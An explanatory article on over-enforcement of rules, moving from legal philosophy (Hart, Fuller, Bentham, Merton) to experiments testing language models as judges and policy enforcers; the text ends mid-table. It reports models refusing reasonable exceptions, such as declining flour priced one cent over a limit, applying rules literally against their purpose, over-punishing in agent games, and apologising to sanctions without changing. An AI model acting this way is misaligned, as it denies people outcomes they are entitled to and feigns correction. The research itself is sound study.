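# Over-enforcement of group rules by AI agents

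## What it means to enforce a rule past its purpose

Over-enforcement is the punishment of an act that does not harm what a rule protects, or punishment that does more harm than it prevents. Suppose a restaurant owner puts up a "No dogs" sign because unruly pets disturb the customers, then turns away a blind man with a well-trained guide dog. The owner is following the wording of the sign but not its purpose, because this dog disturbs nobody. Under-enforcement is the opposite mistake of failing to punish an act that harms what a rule protects, when punishing it would do more good than harm. Lawyers and sociologists have long studied both mistakes. They now matter for artificial intelligence as well, because researchers have begun to test AI agents as judges, punishers and lawmakers for groups.

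### Wording and purpose

A rule's purpose is the good it exists to bring about or the harm it exists to prevent. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) uses four versions of the restaurant example to test how far people and AI models rely on purpose and how far on wording. A customer with an unruly dog violates both the wording and the purpose. Colleagues who meet for dinner violate neither. The blind man's guide dog violates only the wording, and a customer with a naughty pet monkey violates only the purpose. The guide dog and the monkey are conflict cases, in which wording and purpose lead to opposite verdicts. Only conflict cases can show which one a judge follows, because the verdict in the other two versions is the same either way.

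Better drafting can reduce conflicts between a rule and its purpose but cannot eliminate them. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained why in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991). A rule is a generalisation that applies to a class of events, and that class only roughly matches what the rule-maker cares about. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, yet some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and some adults do not. Schauer calls a rule overinclusive where it covers harmless cases and underinclusive where it leaves out harmful ones, and the driving age is both. Even a rule that fits its purpose perfectly now may fit badly in a situation that nobody imagined when writing it. An owner who adds "except guide dogs" to a "no dogs" sign helps blind customers, but the exception is also a generalisation and would let in a guide dog that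 barks all evening.

The best-known example in this literature is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park, which the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined in 1958. Hart wrote that the rule plainly excludes cars, but he left unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy automobiles. He concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases in which a judge has to think about what the rule is for. The Harvard law professor Lon Fuller replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) that judges need to consider the rule's purpose even in the core. He asked whether the rule would keep out a working military truck that local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial.

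Fuller's second example is closer to the guide dog. A statute makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station, and the police arrest two men. One is a passenger who nodded off sitting upright at three in the morning because his train was late. The other brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but the police reached him before he fell asleep. Only the passenger has broken the letter of the law, although the law was meant to stop people from doing what the second man did. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Schauer prefers this example to the truck. Someone could argue that a truck fixed to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, so the rule's wording and purpose agree after all, but there is no similar way to argue that the passenger was not asleep.

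The difference matters when counting over-enforcement. A guard who turns away a child on roller skates may have read an unclear word broadly, while one who arrests the sleeping passenger has read a clear word correctly and still defeated the rule's purpose. Purposes can also be unclear. Schauer notes that Fuller meant the purpose a reasonable person would see in a law, which may differ from what its drafters intended. Nunes and colleagues avoid this difficulty by stating the purpose in the text of each case.

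Schauer places the ways of deciding a conflict case on a continuum. In what he calls rule-based decision-making, the rule is a reason to follow its terms even when they produce the wrong result. A "particularistic" decision-maker treats the rule as a rule of thumb and departs from it whenever it gives the wrong result. Someone in between looks for the best decision in each case but counts the value of having a rule as one consideration. There are serious arguments for applying rules rigidly, including that it makes decisions predictable and limits officials' power.

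Following a rule's purpose is also narrower than doing whatever is best overall. If the restaurant had banned dogs for hygiene, admitting a guide dog would undermine that purpose to some extent, and the case for admitting it would rest on a blind person's need for the dog. An enforcer who excludes the dog may then be making a moral mistake without having misread the purpose. Schauer adds that letting the guide dog in narrows the rule, whereas throwing out a pig or a bear under a sign that mentions only dogs widens it, and widening usually looks like the larger claim of authority. An enforcer might therefore be right to excuse guide dogs freely and still hesitate to throw out other animals, although Schauer warns that this depends on which errors of official power one fears more.

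### How enforcement overshoots

Many of a group's rules are norms, which no authority needs to write down. A norm is a rule about acceptable behaviour that members uphold by reacting to those who follow or break it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) uses a stricter definition adapted from research on animals. Under that definition, animals in a dry landscape that all drink at the same waterhole are not following a norm, because the landscape explains their behaviour. A norm requires members who can affect one another and have something to gain or lose. It must also be one of several patterns that similar groups could have settled on, such as driving on the left or the right.

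Reactions to rule-breakers can be excessive in more than one way, and Jeremy Bentham described most of them in his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). In the chapter *Cases Unmeet for Punishment*, he argued that all punishment is itself a harm, so only preventing a greater harm can justify it. Punishment is "groundless" when the act did no harm on the whole. It is "inefficacious" when it cannot prevent the harm, for instance because the offender could not have known the rule. It is "unprofitable" when it does more harm than it prevents, and "needless" when something less harmful, such as explaining the rule, would work as well.

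Punishing a harmless act is the most familiar form of over-enforcement, as in the cases of the guide dog and the sleeping passenger. This form also includes punishing acts whose benefits outweigh their harm. Schauer's 2008 article mentions an old example from the jurist Samuel Pufendorf, in which a surgeon breaks a law against drawing blood in the streets by performing an emergency operation.

An enforcer can also punish a harmful act too heavily. The unruly dog does spoil other people's dinner, but a lifetime ban for one noisy evening may be worse than the noise. AI agents made this kind of mistake in an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, which Anagnou and Salge describe. The agents donated resources to one another and could spend resources to punish. Agents running on Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, punished so much that they lost resources, while agents running on Anthropic's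 Claude 3.5 Sonnet punished sparingly and did somewhat better.

People also keep enforcing rules after the conditions that justified them have gone. Suppose the restaurant closes its dining room and sells only takeaway food through a window. A barking dog in the queue now bothers hardly anyone, but the staff still send its owner away. This error is harder to notice than the others because the act, the rule and the punishment are the same as when the punishment made sense, so the enforcer has to notice that the surroundings have changed.

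Groups do not always correct such errors. Boyd and Richerson (1992), cited by Anagnou and Salge, showed that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, whatever its other consequences. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of norms among AI agents, describes explicit rules as precise but rigid, and social norms as able to adapt to new circumstances through ordinary interaction. The two claims are compatible. Members of a group can let a useless norm lapse without a vote or formal repeal, but as long as they keep punishing one another for breaking it, each has a reason to keep obeying.

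### Weighing a punishment

A simple balance covers all of these cases:

*net benefit of punishing = expected harm averted − cost to the enforcer − loss to the punished − side effects on the group*

The expected harm averted is the drop in the probability of further harm, multiplied by the size of that harm. It should include harm from offences that the punishment deters other people from committing, since Bentham thought the example to others was the most important end of punishment. The side effects include the distress of the offender's friends and family and the burden on people who obey the rule, such as a blind customer who stays at home because of the sign. They also include the loss of the offender's contributions to the group, which Bentham thought could make it unwise to punish someone whose services were unusually valuable. The group over-enforces if it punishes when the total is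 negative, and under-enforces if nobody punishes when the total is positive.

In an invented example, the owner of the unruly dog has a 60 per cent chance of bringing it back if there is no punishment, and another visit would reduce the other diners' enjoyment by 20 units. A one-month ban lowers the chance to 10 per cent, so it averts (0.6 − 0.1) × 20 = 10 units of expected harm. The staff lose 1 unit by enforcing the ban, the owner loses 4, and friends who would have eaten with the owner lose 2. The net benefit is 10 − 1 − 4 − 2 = 3, so the ban is worth imposing. A lifetime ban lowers the chance to zero and averts 12 units of expected harm, but the owner loses 12.

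| Case | Harm averted | Enforcer's cost | Loss to the punished | Side effects | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unruly dog, one-month ban | 10 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Unruly dog, lifetime ban | 12 | 1 | 12 | 2 | −3 |
| Guide dog, one-month ban | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | −7 |
| Unruly dog in the takeaway queue (possible harm now 2), one-month ban | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | −6 |

The most disputable column is the loss to the punished. Bentham counted an offender's suffering like anyone else's. Someone who thinks offenders deserve to suffer might leave it out, which would bring the lifetime ban to plus 9 but keep the guide dog and the takeaway queue negative, at minus 3 and minus 2. Claims that an enforcer punished too severely therefore depend on the moral assumption that an offender's suffering counts, which claims about pointless punishment mostly don't need. The side effects are uncertain in a different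 way, and they can be gains, for instance if enforcing a useless rule shows newcomers that the group takes its useful rules seriously.

Anagnou and Salge warn that an AI agent may respond to a sanction by apologizing and promising to change, then carry on as before. A punishment that changes only what the agent writes prevents no harm, so the effort and resources that go into it are wasted.

### Officials who serve the rule

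People sometimes go on enforcing a rule when it plainly does more harm than good. The sociologist Robert K. Merton offered an explanation in a 1940 essay, later included in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). A bureaucracy needs its officials to behave reliably, so it trains them to be devoted to the rules. It makes them slightly more devoted than necessary, as an engineer builds a bridge to carry more than the expected load. In time the officials come to treat the rules as absolute and forget their purpose. Merton calls this the displacement of goals, because following the rules began as a means and has become the goal. When a case arises that the rule-makers did not foresee, the officials cannot adapt, and the discipline that generally makes the organisation efficient makes it inefficient in that case.

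Merton's main illustration is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence in the United States. The authorities held that he had not met this condition because he had left the country to serve on Byrd's expedition, although he had travelled on a ship under the American flag and lived at an American base in Antarctica. The naturalisation bureau's reason was that counting the base as American soil would have meant taking a position on an international question outside its authority. That reason makes the decision less absurd than it first looks, and the case shows how hard it can be to tell displaced goals from a proper respect for the limits of one's office. Merton's essay offers a theory with illustrations and does not measure how often officials behave this way.

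Merton traced the attitude to working conditions such as pensions, promotion by seniority and a shared pride in the craft. AI agents have none of these, so if they cling to rules in a similar way, the cause must be something else. Anagnou and Salge suggest it could be the instructions and payoffs that an experimenter writes into the agent's prompt, or tendencies that the model acquired in training, either from human writing or from people who rewarded the answers they preferred.

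### AI agents as judges, enforcers and governors

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. By itself it only produces text. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) that an agent consists of such a model plus a "harness", ordinary computer code that runs the model in a loop. The harness writes a prompt that describes the model's role, the situation and what has happened so far. The model replies, perhaps with a decision to fine another agent. The harness carries out that decision, records the result and writes the next prompt. An LLM agent is therefore a large language model with a role, a memory and a set of actions, which chooses what to do step by step.

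An agent society is a simulation in which several LLM agents interact over many rounds under shared rules. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the agents must pursue their own objectives, live under common rules, make their own decisions, and interact in large numbers over a long time. The paper argues that no existing system meets all four conditions. One well-known simulation had 10,000 agents, for example, but its designers fixed the rules and gave the agents cooperative goals. Results from small simulations may therefore not carry over to large populations of agents that work for competing owners.

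Researchers have given LLM agents three roles in experiments on rules. One is the judge, which reads a case and says whether someone broke a rule. Nunes and colleagues gave models this role in the restaurant cases, and nobody lost anything as a result of the verdicts. This kind of experiment can show whether a judge confuses a rule's wording with its purpose, but not whether it would punish when the losses from punishing are too great.

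An enforcer can report, fine, exclude or otherwise punish others for breaking a rule, and often gives up some of its own resources to do so. In *Outraged AI* (2025), for example, LLM agents watched one party treat another unfairly and decided whether to sacrifice some of their own resources to punish the unfair party. Because the experimenters set the size of the sacrifice, they can see whether an agent punishes less when it has to give up more.

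A governor can make, change or repeal the rules, alone or by vote. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery, discuss laws, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. Laws that pass take effect automatically and stay in force in later rounds. A governor can over-enforce without punishing anyone directly, by passing a law with no exception for harmless cases or by leaving an old law in place after conditions have changed.

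## Judging whether a rule was broken: short cases and a mock court

The simplest way to look for over-enforcement is to show a model a finished case and ask for a verdict. Two research teams have done this, and their results seem to conflict. In short everyday cases, models considered a rule's purpose as well as its wording, much as people do. In a mock court, the strongest models applied the legal doctrine in every run, while real federal judges applied it about half the time.

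### The pull of wording and the pull of purpose

Researchers tried such cases on people first. Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, used the dispute between Hart and Fuller to study what rules are in the eyes of those who have to follow them. Nunes and colleagues extended this work to 13 models in five experiments. In the main design, a judge reads all four versions of a case and rates the statement that the protagonist broke the rule, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Only the two dogs break the restaurant rule's wording, and only the unruly dog and the monkey defeat its purpose, so a researcher can work out from the four ratings how strongly each factor pulls on the judge:

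*pull of wording = average rating of the two dogs − average rating of the monkey and the colleagues*

*pull of purpose = average rating of the unruly dog and the monkey − average rating of the guide dog and the colleagues*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the guide dog's rating minus the monkey's. A judge who cares more about wording therefore rates the guide dog as the clearer violation, and the difference measures how much more the judge cares about wording.

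In the first experiment, 115 people and four models available in 2024 judged whether someone had broken rules about dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals. The researchers ran each model 240 times. On cases published in earlier studies, breaking a rule's wording raised people's ratings by about 3.1 points. It raised the models' ratings by 3.1 to 4.2 points, while going against the rule's purpose raised them by 1.7 to 2.6.

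Models might have seen the published cases, and perhaps people's answers to them, during training. Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote matching cases that appeared online only after the models' training data ended, replacing the guide dog with a disabled man's service dog and the monkey with a squawking parrot. In the new cases, the effect of wording on the models' answers fell to between 2.6 and 3.5 points and the effect of purpose rose to between 2.4 and 3.2, so the two were almost equal. People also gave wording a little less weight in the new cases. The researchers had designed the two sets to be equivalent and could not explain the difference. Models and people shifted in the same direction, which is good evidence against memorisation. The shift also shows that the weight a model gives to wording can change with details the experimenters did not notice, so no single figure describes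 it.

A second experiment used four newer and cheaper models that a court or company might run in bulk. The researchers reworded the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the case, and reversed the rating scale. Neither change removed the effect of the rule's wording or purpose. Wording had roughly twice the effect of purpose, with estimates of 1.75 to 2.72 for wording and 0.8 to 1.19 for purpose. The models' average ratings followed people's closely, with a median correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match.

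People disagreed with one another far more than repeated runs of the same model did. In the first experiment, the typical spread of ratings for a case (the standard deviation) was 1.16 points among people and just under 0.6 for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, even though the researchers had tuned each model's randomness to bring its spread as close as possible to the human one. If a hundred restaurants each asked a different person about the guide dog, some would let it in, but if they all asked the same model, most would get the same answer, even if it was wrong.

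These ratings also don't measure enforcement. Someone can agree that the blind man broke the rule and still think it absurd to turn him away. Other experiments test directly whether a model that finds a violation would then grant an exception.

People who appear to follow a rule's purpose may really be following their own sense of right and wrong, and the two can lead to different verdicts when the rule-maker's aim is bad. In *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (2023), Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues gave 127 students in Ireland rules that had either a good purpose or a bad one. One rule admitted only trained personnel to a nuclear power plant's control room. For some students its aim was to prevent accidents, and for others it was to hide inhumane research on radiation. Defeating a good purpose raised ratings of rule-breaking by 2.0 points, while defeating a bad one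 raised them by only 0.35, too little to distinguish from chance. The students' moral disapproval of the act accounted for the difference. The four rules in the first experiment on models all had respectable aims, so it cannot show whether the models were following the rules' purposes or their own moral judgments.

### Less time, more thought

People become more literal when they have time to think. In another experiment, Flanagan and colleagues made some participants answer within four seconds and others wait fifteen. Under time pressure, breaking a rule's wording made people about 48 percentage points more likely to find a violation, and defeating its purpose made them 39 points more likely. After the delay, the figures were 66 and 24. The researchers suggest that people react morally at first, then set that reaction aside when they have time.

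Nunes and colleagues added reminders to the prompts telling the models either that they had only four seconds to answer or that they had to reflect for fifteen. The reminders could not change how long a model worked, because each answer was a single number that took the same computation either way, so they gave a model no reason to change its answer. They still affected the answers of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, though not those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. The table shows how often the two affected models judged that the rule was broken in the conflict cases. For people, the pulls described above explain the gap between the two conditions.

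| Judge and instruction | Only wording violated | Only purpose violated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, reflect for 15 seconds | 98% | 24% | 74 |
| Claude 3 Opus, answer in 4 seconds | 89% | 18% | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, reflect for 15 seconds | 70% | 49% | 21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, answer in 4 seconds | 54% | 46% | 8 |
| People, 15-second delay | | | about 42 |
| People, 4-second limit | | | about 9 |

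Claude 3 Opus was far more literal than people were at either speed. It found a violation in nearly all the cases that did no harm to the rule's purpose, and in fewer than a quarter of those that did. An enforcer that acted on these verdicts would punish the guide dog's owner and let the monkey stay, so the same literal reading would cause both over-enforcement and under-enforcement. Making such a judge more lenient would not help much, since it would miss even more of the harmful cases.

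The four newer models all reacted to the reminders, but in different ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash became more literal when told to wait, as people do, while Qwen 3 and GPT-5 Mini gave purpose more weight. Many of these reactions disappeared when the researchers reworded the system prompt or asked for yes or no instead of a number. The main effects of wording and purpose remained after every such change.

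Many recent models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much text the model produces before it answers. Unlike a reminder about seconds, this setting changes how much the model deliberates. Nunes and colleagues tried low, medium and high effort on five models released by July 2026. Three of them, including GPT-5.5, showed no detectable change. In Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of the rule's wording fell from 79 percentage points at low effort to 69 at high effort, whereas a delay increases it in people. GPT-OSS, an openly downloadable OpenAI model, found fewer violations at medium and high effort than at low. The researchers also read a small sample of the text produced before the answers, mostly from GPT-OSS. In it, the models tended to argue from the wording even when the conduct violated only the rule's purpose, and they rarely mentioned what the rule was for. Raising the reasoning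 effort therefore doesn't reliably make an AI judge less literal.

### A car accident before an AI judge

The restaurant cases are a few lines long. For *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a realistic court file that Klerman and Spamann (2022) had already given to 61 US federal judges for *Law Matters*. A passenger was severely injured in a car her friend was driving. A court has valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would allow her the whole sum, but Kansas law limits such damages to $250,000. The judge has to decide only which state's law applies, a question lawyers call choice of law.

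The experimenters varied three things, each in two ways:

- The court sits in Wyoming or in South Dakota. Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which the court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived.
- The accident happens in Kansas and both people live in Nebraska, or the other way round.
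- Either the injured passenger or the driver is the more sympathetic person, for example a paramedic as opposed to a drug dealer.

This 2×2×2 design gives eight versions of the case. Under the doctrine, only one state's law applies in each version, and the sympathetic details should make no difference. If the accident happened in Kansas, a Wyoming court should apply Kansas law and cap the damages, while a South Dakota court should apply Nebraska law to the same accident and award the full amount.

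Posner and Saran ran GPT-5 25 times on each version, and it chose the correct state in all 200 runs. The judges, who had 50 minutes each, chose correctly 52 per cent of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party to a statistically significant degree.

The experiment varied how sympathetic the parties were, but not the purpose of the rule. The law's wording and purpose don't conflict in any version, unlike in the guide dog case. GPT-5's perfect score shows that it could find the right doctrine in a long file and ignore irrelevant personal details. The score isn't evidence of what GPT-5 would do if wording and purpose did conflict.

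The judges' 52 per cent combines results under two different legal tests. Of the 61 judges, 13 worked under Wyoming's firm rule, and 10 of them chose correctly. The other 48 worked under South Dakota's standard, and 22 chose correctly. Posner and Saran doubt that the other 26 were all wrong. The legal guide behind the South Dakota standard lists several things to weigh, including where the injury happened, and says only that the state where both people live is "likely" to have the closest connection. A judge who chose the place of the accident may have used the discretion that the standard gives. Without the South Dakota cases, GPT-5 was correct 100 times out of 100 and the judges 10 times out of 13, a much smaller gap that rests on very few people.

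But discretion cannot explain all of the departures. Posner and Saran also read the judges' written explanations and found that 14 of the 26 South Dakota judges who departed from the expected answer thought the two people lived in different states because one had moved after the accident. The legal test is where they lived at the time of the accident, so this was a mistake on any reading of the standard.

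Some judges may also have been trying to do justice. The judges applied the Kansas cap in 31 per cent of cases, although the doctrine called for it in 46 per cent. Two of the three Wyoming judges who departed from the rule invoked a public policy exception, which spared the passenger the cap. Posner and Saran suggest that a standard gives judges "cover" for such decisions. The sample is too small to establish this, and Klerman and Spamann reported at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions at all.

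Other models' scores varied widely. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92 and GPT-4o 90, while Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50. GPT-4.1 always followed South Dakota's standard and never Wyoming's rule. It seems to have defaulted to the state where both people lived, even in a court with a different rule, and so consistently enforced the wrong rule there.

### The role of judge, or the kind of rule?

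The mock court may have been strict because of the role GPT-5 was given. Posner and Saran told it that it was a federal judge, whereas Nunes and colleagues told their models that they were taking part in a study. Perhaps a model that plays a judge imitates the official picture of judges as people who apply the law and keep their feelings out of it.

Posner and Saran had tested this idea on GPT-4o in an earlier paper, *Judge AI* (2026), which uses an appeal by a military officer convicted of aiding war crimes. The legal question is whether his help had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. Half of the participants received an earlier decision that supported the conviction, and half received one that undermined it. The officer was either remorseful and later worked for reconciliation, or unrepentant and mocked the tribunal. Spamann and Klöhn had given the same case to 31 federal judges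 in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016). The earlier decision had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rates at which they upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two versions of the officer. By contrast, 91 law students in a later experiment followed precedent and ignored the officer's character.

GPT-4o behaved like the students. The clearest test was the remorseful officer whose conviction the precedent supported. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, the students in about 91 per cent of cases and the judges in 40 per cent. Posner and Saran then tried to talk the model out of its strictness:

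- They told it that real judges feel sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. It still treated the two men alike.
- They told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who gives weight to the moral and social results of a decision. It upheld the conviction and offered policy reasons for doing so.
- They asked it to evaluate the trial court as a legal scholar, and it followed precedent even more closely. It also began to treat the two men differently, which Posner and Saran count as a step towards the judges. As they describe the result, though, it agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic man, and the judges had done the opposite.
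- They asked it to imagine that it was a subject in a social science experiment, and its verdicts followed the original pattern.

If the role of judge had caused the strictness, the last two changes should have reduced it. GPT-5 has not been tested in a comparable way. Posner and Saran told it that it was in an experiment, and it still scored 100 per cent, but they also called it a federal judge in the same prompt.

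Models can describe other ways of judging even when they do not adopt them. After reading a story by Fuller in which five judges disagree about a killing, GPT-4o predicted that two of them would uphold the officer's conviction, two would overturn it and one would abstain. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten newer models to predict how an unnamed judge had voted in divided decisions of the US Supreme Court. Without information about the judge, the models could do no better than 50 per cent, because each case had one judge on either side. With a profile of the judge's legal philosophy, they averaged 62 per cent, and the best model reached 71 per cent. A detailed profile might therefore change a model's own verdicts more than a one-word role does, although predicting a judge's vote is a different task from reaching a verdict.

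In *Silicon Formalism*, the kind of rule also affected how strict some models were, but the strength of the model mattered more. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o were strictest under firm rules, which leave less room for judgement than standards. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed no such difference, because they treated the vague standard as if it had a single right answer.

The experiments tested different kinds of conflict, and that difference explains more. Nunes and colleagues stated each rule's purpose in the case and built conflicts between purpose and wording. The mock court set doctrine and precedent against a party's personal history. A model could give weight to a rule's purpose and still disregard sympathy, since the purpose bears on the rule and a driver's job does not. The form of the answer also differed. A model that leans slightly but consistently towards wording will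 show a modest gap on a seven-point scale and score near 100 per cent when it has to choose between two states. So the two sets of results are compatible. None of these experiments isolated the effect of the role, which would require giving a model the same conflict case once as a judge and once as an ordinary participant.

### Should a judge be this strict?

Lawyers call the strict style of judging formalism. Its defenders accept that rules sometimes give bad results, but argue that a judge who is allowed to depart from them will do more damage overall.

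Their first concern is predictability. In a survey experiment reported in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (2022), people across 15 countries generally relied more on a rule's letter than on its spirit, and legal experts did so more than laypeople. Hannikainen and colleagues then asked pairs of people to try to give matching verdicts without communicating, and rewarding them for matching made their verdicts more literal. People who disagree about what is right can still coordinate on the literal meaning of a rule. For example, a restaurant's customers may disagree about which animals are a nuisance but agree on which ones are dogs.

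AI judges offer this benefit only if their answers are consistent. Posner and Saran cite a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which some older models changed their answer to the same legal question in up to half of the cases tested.

Formalists also want equal treatment. A judge who looks only at the law gives the same answer to two people with the same legal position. In the war crimes case, two such men had very different prospects because one was easier to like. The judges' written reasons never mentioned this, so neither man could have challenged it on appeal.

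The related claim that firm rules leave less room for bias has weaker support. Critics of open-ended standards such as South Dakota's had predicted that judges would use them to favour plaintiffs. In a summary of their car accident experiment, Spamann and Klerman (2023) reported some bias towards the plaintiff under both the standard and the firm rule.

Strictness can even serve a rule's purpose. Posner and Saran discuss a 2018 study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues. New York law told judges to consider only whether a defendant was likely to flee, but many also considered the seriousness of the crime and the danger to the public. Using a statistical model that predicted only flight risk could have cut the number of people jailed by 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. The legislature had wanted to keep those other considerations out, so judges who used their own sense of what mattered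 were over-enforcing, and departed from the law's aim as well as its wording.

Legal realists reply that few laws pose one measurable question with a clear answer, as the bail statute does. Most are incomplete, and judges have to fill the gaps. Flanagan and colleagues describe a 2019 Irish case that resembles Balchen's. An Australian applying for citizenship needed a year of "continuous residence", and the High Court decided that even a day trip abroad would break it. The Court of Appeal called this "overly literal" and allowed up to six weeks of travel. A perfectly formalist judge could not have reached that result. Realists think such departures keep the law tolerable, which helps people keep accepting it. *Speaking of Language* (2026) notes that some scholars also deny that literal reading is as neutral as it looks. Somebody still has to choose a meaning in Hart's debatable cases.

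Posner and Saran lean towards the realists, partly because GPT-4o decided like a student. Unless students are better judges than professionals, they argue, GPT-4o must be the worse judge. This is the weakest step in their case, because experience could make judges better overall and still leave them more open to a defendant's charm. About one in ten of the judges in the war crimes experiment also wrote reasons that contradicted their own verdict. A stronger argument for human judges is that they differ in philosophy and experience, so when one makes an error, another may resist it. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) warn in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that a model tends to settle on one meaning for a term with several legitimate ones, and that this choice can then spread to everyone who uses the model. GPT-5's unanimous reading of a standard that Posner and Saran consider open is a possible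 example.

Posner and Saran suggest that AI might decide low-stakes disputes where the rule is mechanical and people broadly agree that it should apply mechanically, with human judges able to review the result. A "No dogs" rule seems to fit that description, but applying it mechanically would turn away a person with a guide dog. Reviewers would need a way to learn of such cases even when the person does not appeal.

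## Granting exceptions to a policy

Someone who decides that a guide dog breaks the "No dogs" rule still has to decide whether to let it in anyway. Researchers have tested this decision by putting models in charge of a policy, such as a shop's returns policy, and giving them a case that the policy fits badly. They have also asked models to help people get around rules that don't deserve to be followed. Models refused most requests in both kinds of experiment, but they rarely made mistakes when a professional code already included the exception.

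### No cannonballs at summer camp

In 2022, models often could not identify a rule's purpose. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) tested them on 148 cases in which someone might have a good reason to break one of three rules. Two were familiar rules against cutting in line and interfering with other people's property. The researchers invented the third, which forbade children at a summer camp from cannonballing into the pool. In some versions, its purpose was to keep splashes off the paintings in a nearby art tent. The models had to predict whether most people had judged breaking the rule acceptable in each case.

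InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was right 64 per cent of the time when judging whether to allow exceptions to rules. Answering "no" to everything would have scored 61 per cent. In nearly all of its errors, it stuck to the rule where people would have allowed an exception. For example, it forbade cannonballs into a pool even on a day when there was no art class to disturb. When asked separately whether an act went against the rule's purpose, it did about as well as random guessing.

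Jin and colleagues then led the model through questions about the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose before asking for a verdict. Accuracy rose only to 66 per cent, but the errors became less one-sided, with about two thirds of them too strict. Models have since become much better at understanding such cases, so a model that refuses an exception today may have understood the rule's purpose.

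### One cent over the limit

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) uses ten scenarios, each with a simple policy and six versions of a case that breaks it. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and says not to pay more than $10. The cheapest flour in the shop costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the version. Other scenarios involve a customer who wants to return a shirt, a loan applicant with a low credit score, and a driver at a red light who sees someone collapse.

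In December 2024, 303 people in the United States answered one version of each scenario. The researchers gave the same cases to 13 models:

- OpenAI's o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash Lite
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5
- Meta's Llama 3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout

These models came out in 2024 and 2025 and are now old, so their refusal rates may not hold for current ones.

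When the flour cost $10.01, 92.3 per cent of people bought it, while the models almost always refused. People refused more often as the breach grew. When a pizza chain delivered only within 10 miles, 40 per cent of people turned down a customer who lived a hundredth of a mile too far away, and 91 per cent turned down one 15 miles too far. The size of the breach had little effect on most models' decisions. Across the 60 cases, people refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60, than Anthropic's in 58, than Meta's in 55 and than Google's in 48.

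The researchers reordered some versions after seeing people's answers, which partly explains why human refusals fall steadily. The flour prices are in their natural order, however, and show the same pattern.

Some of these cases test a rule's purpose better than others. The shirt company accepts returns only in original condition, presumably so that customers can't wear or damage a shirt and then get a refund. That reason doesn't apply to a customer whose shirt arrived torn, and 72.7 per cent of people accepted the return. The welfare scenario is harder. Families with a monthly income of up to $150 get food stamps immediately, and others may wait up to 45 days. For a family with $151, 79.1 per cent of people approved immediate help. The extra dollar hardly changes how much the family needs food, but the same is true of the next dollar, so making an exception for every close case would soon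 leave no effective limit. A clerk who refuses this family may be too harsh without having misunderstood the rule. Agreeing with most people is therefore an imperfect measure of whether a model follows a rule's purpose.

### Which remedies worked

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues first told several models to decide using an ethical theory, but this barely helped. Using consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, GPT-4o argued that spending the extra cent might upset the friend. Using virtue ethics, which looks at character, it called the purchase a minor breach of integrity. GPT-4o had reacted similarly when Posner and Saran asked it to judge as a legal realist.

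Asking GPT-4o-mini for step-by-step moral reasoning slightly reduced the average gap between its refusal rate and people's, from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. The number of cases with a statistically significant difference also fell, from 60 to 51, but this is weak evidence of improvement. The researchers ran each case only 10 times with this method and 1,000 times without it, and small samples make real differences harder to detect.

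Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples, worked best. The researchers trained GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on people's answers to a single scenario, using either the yes-or-no answer alone or the answer with the person's explanation. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's refusal rate and people's.

| Model | No extra training | Yes/no answers | Answers with explanations | Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios |
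|---|---|---|---|---|
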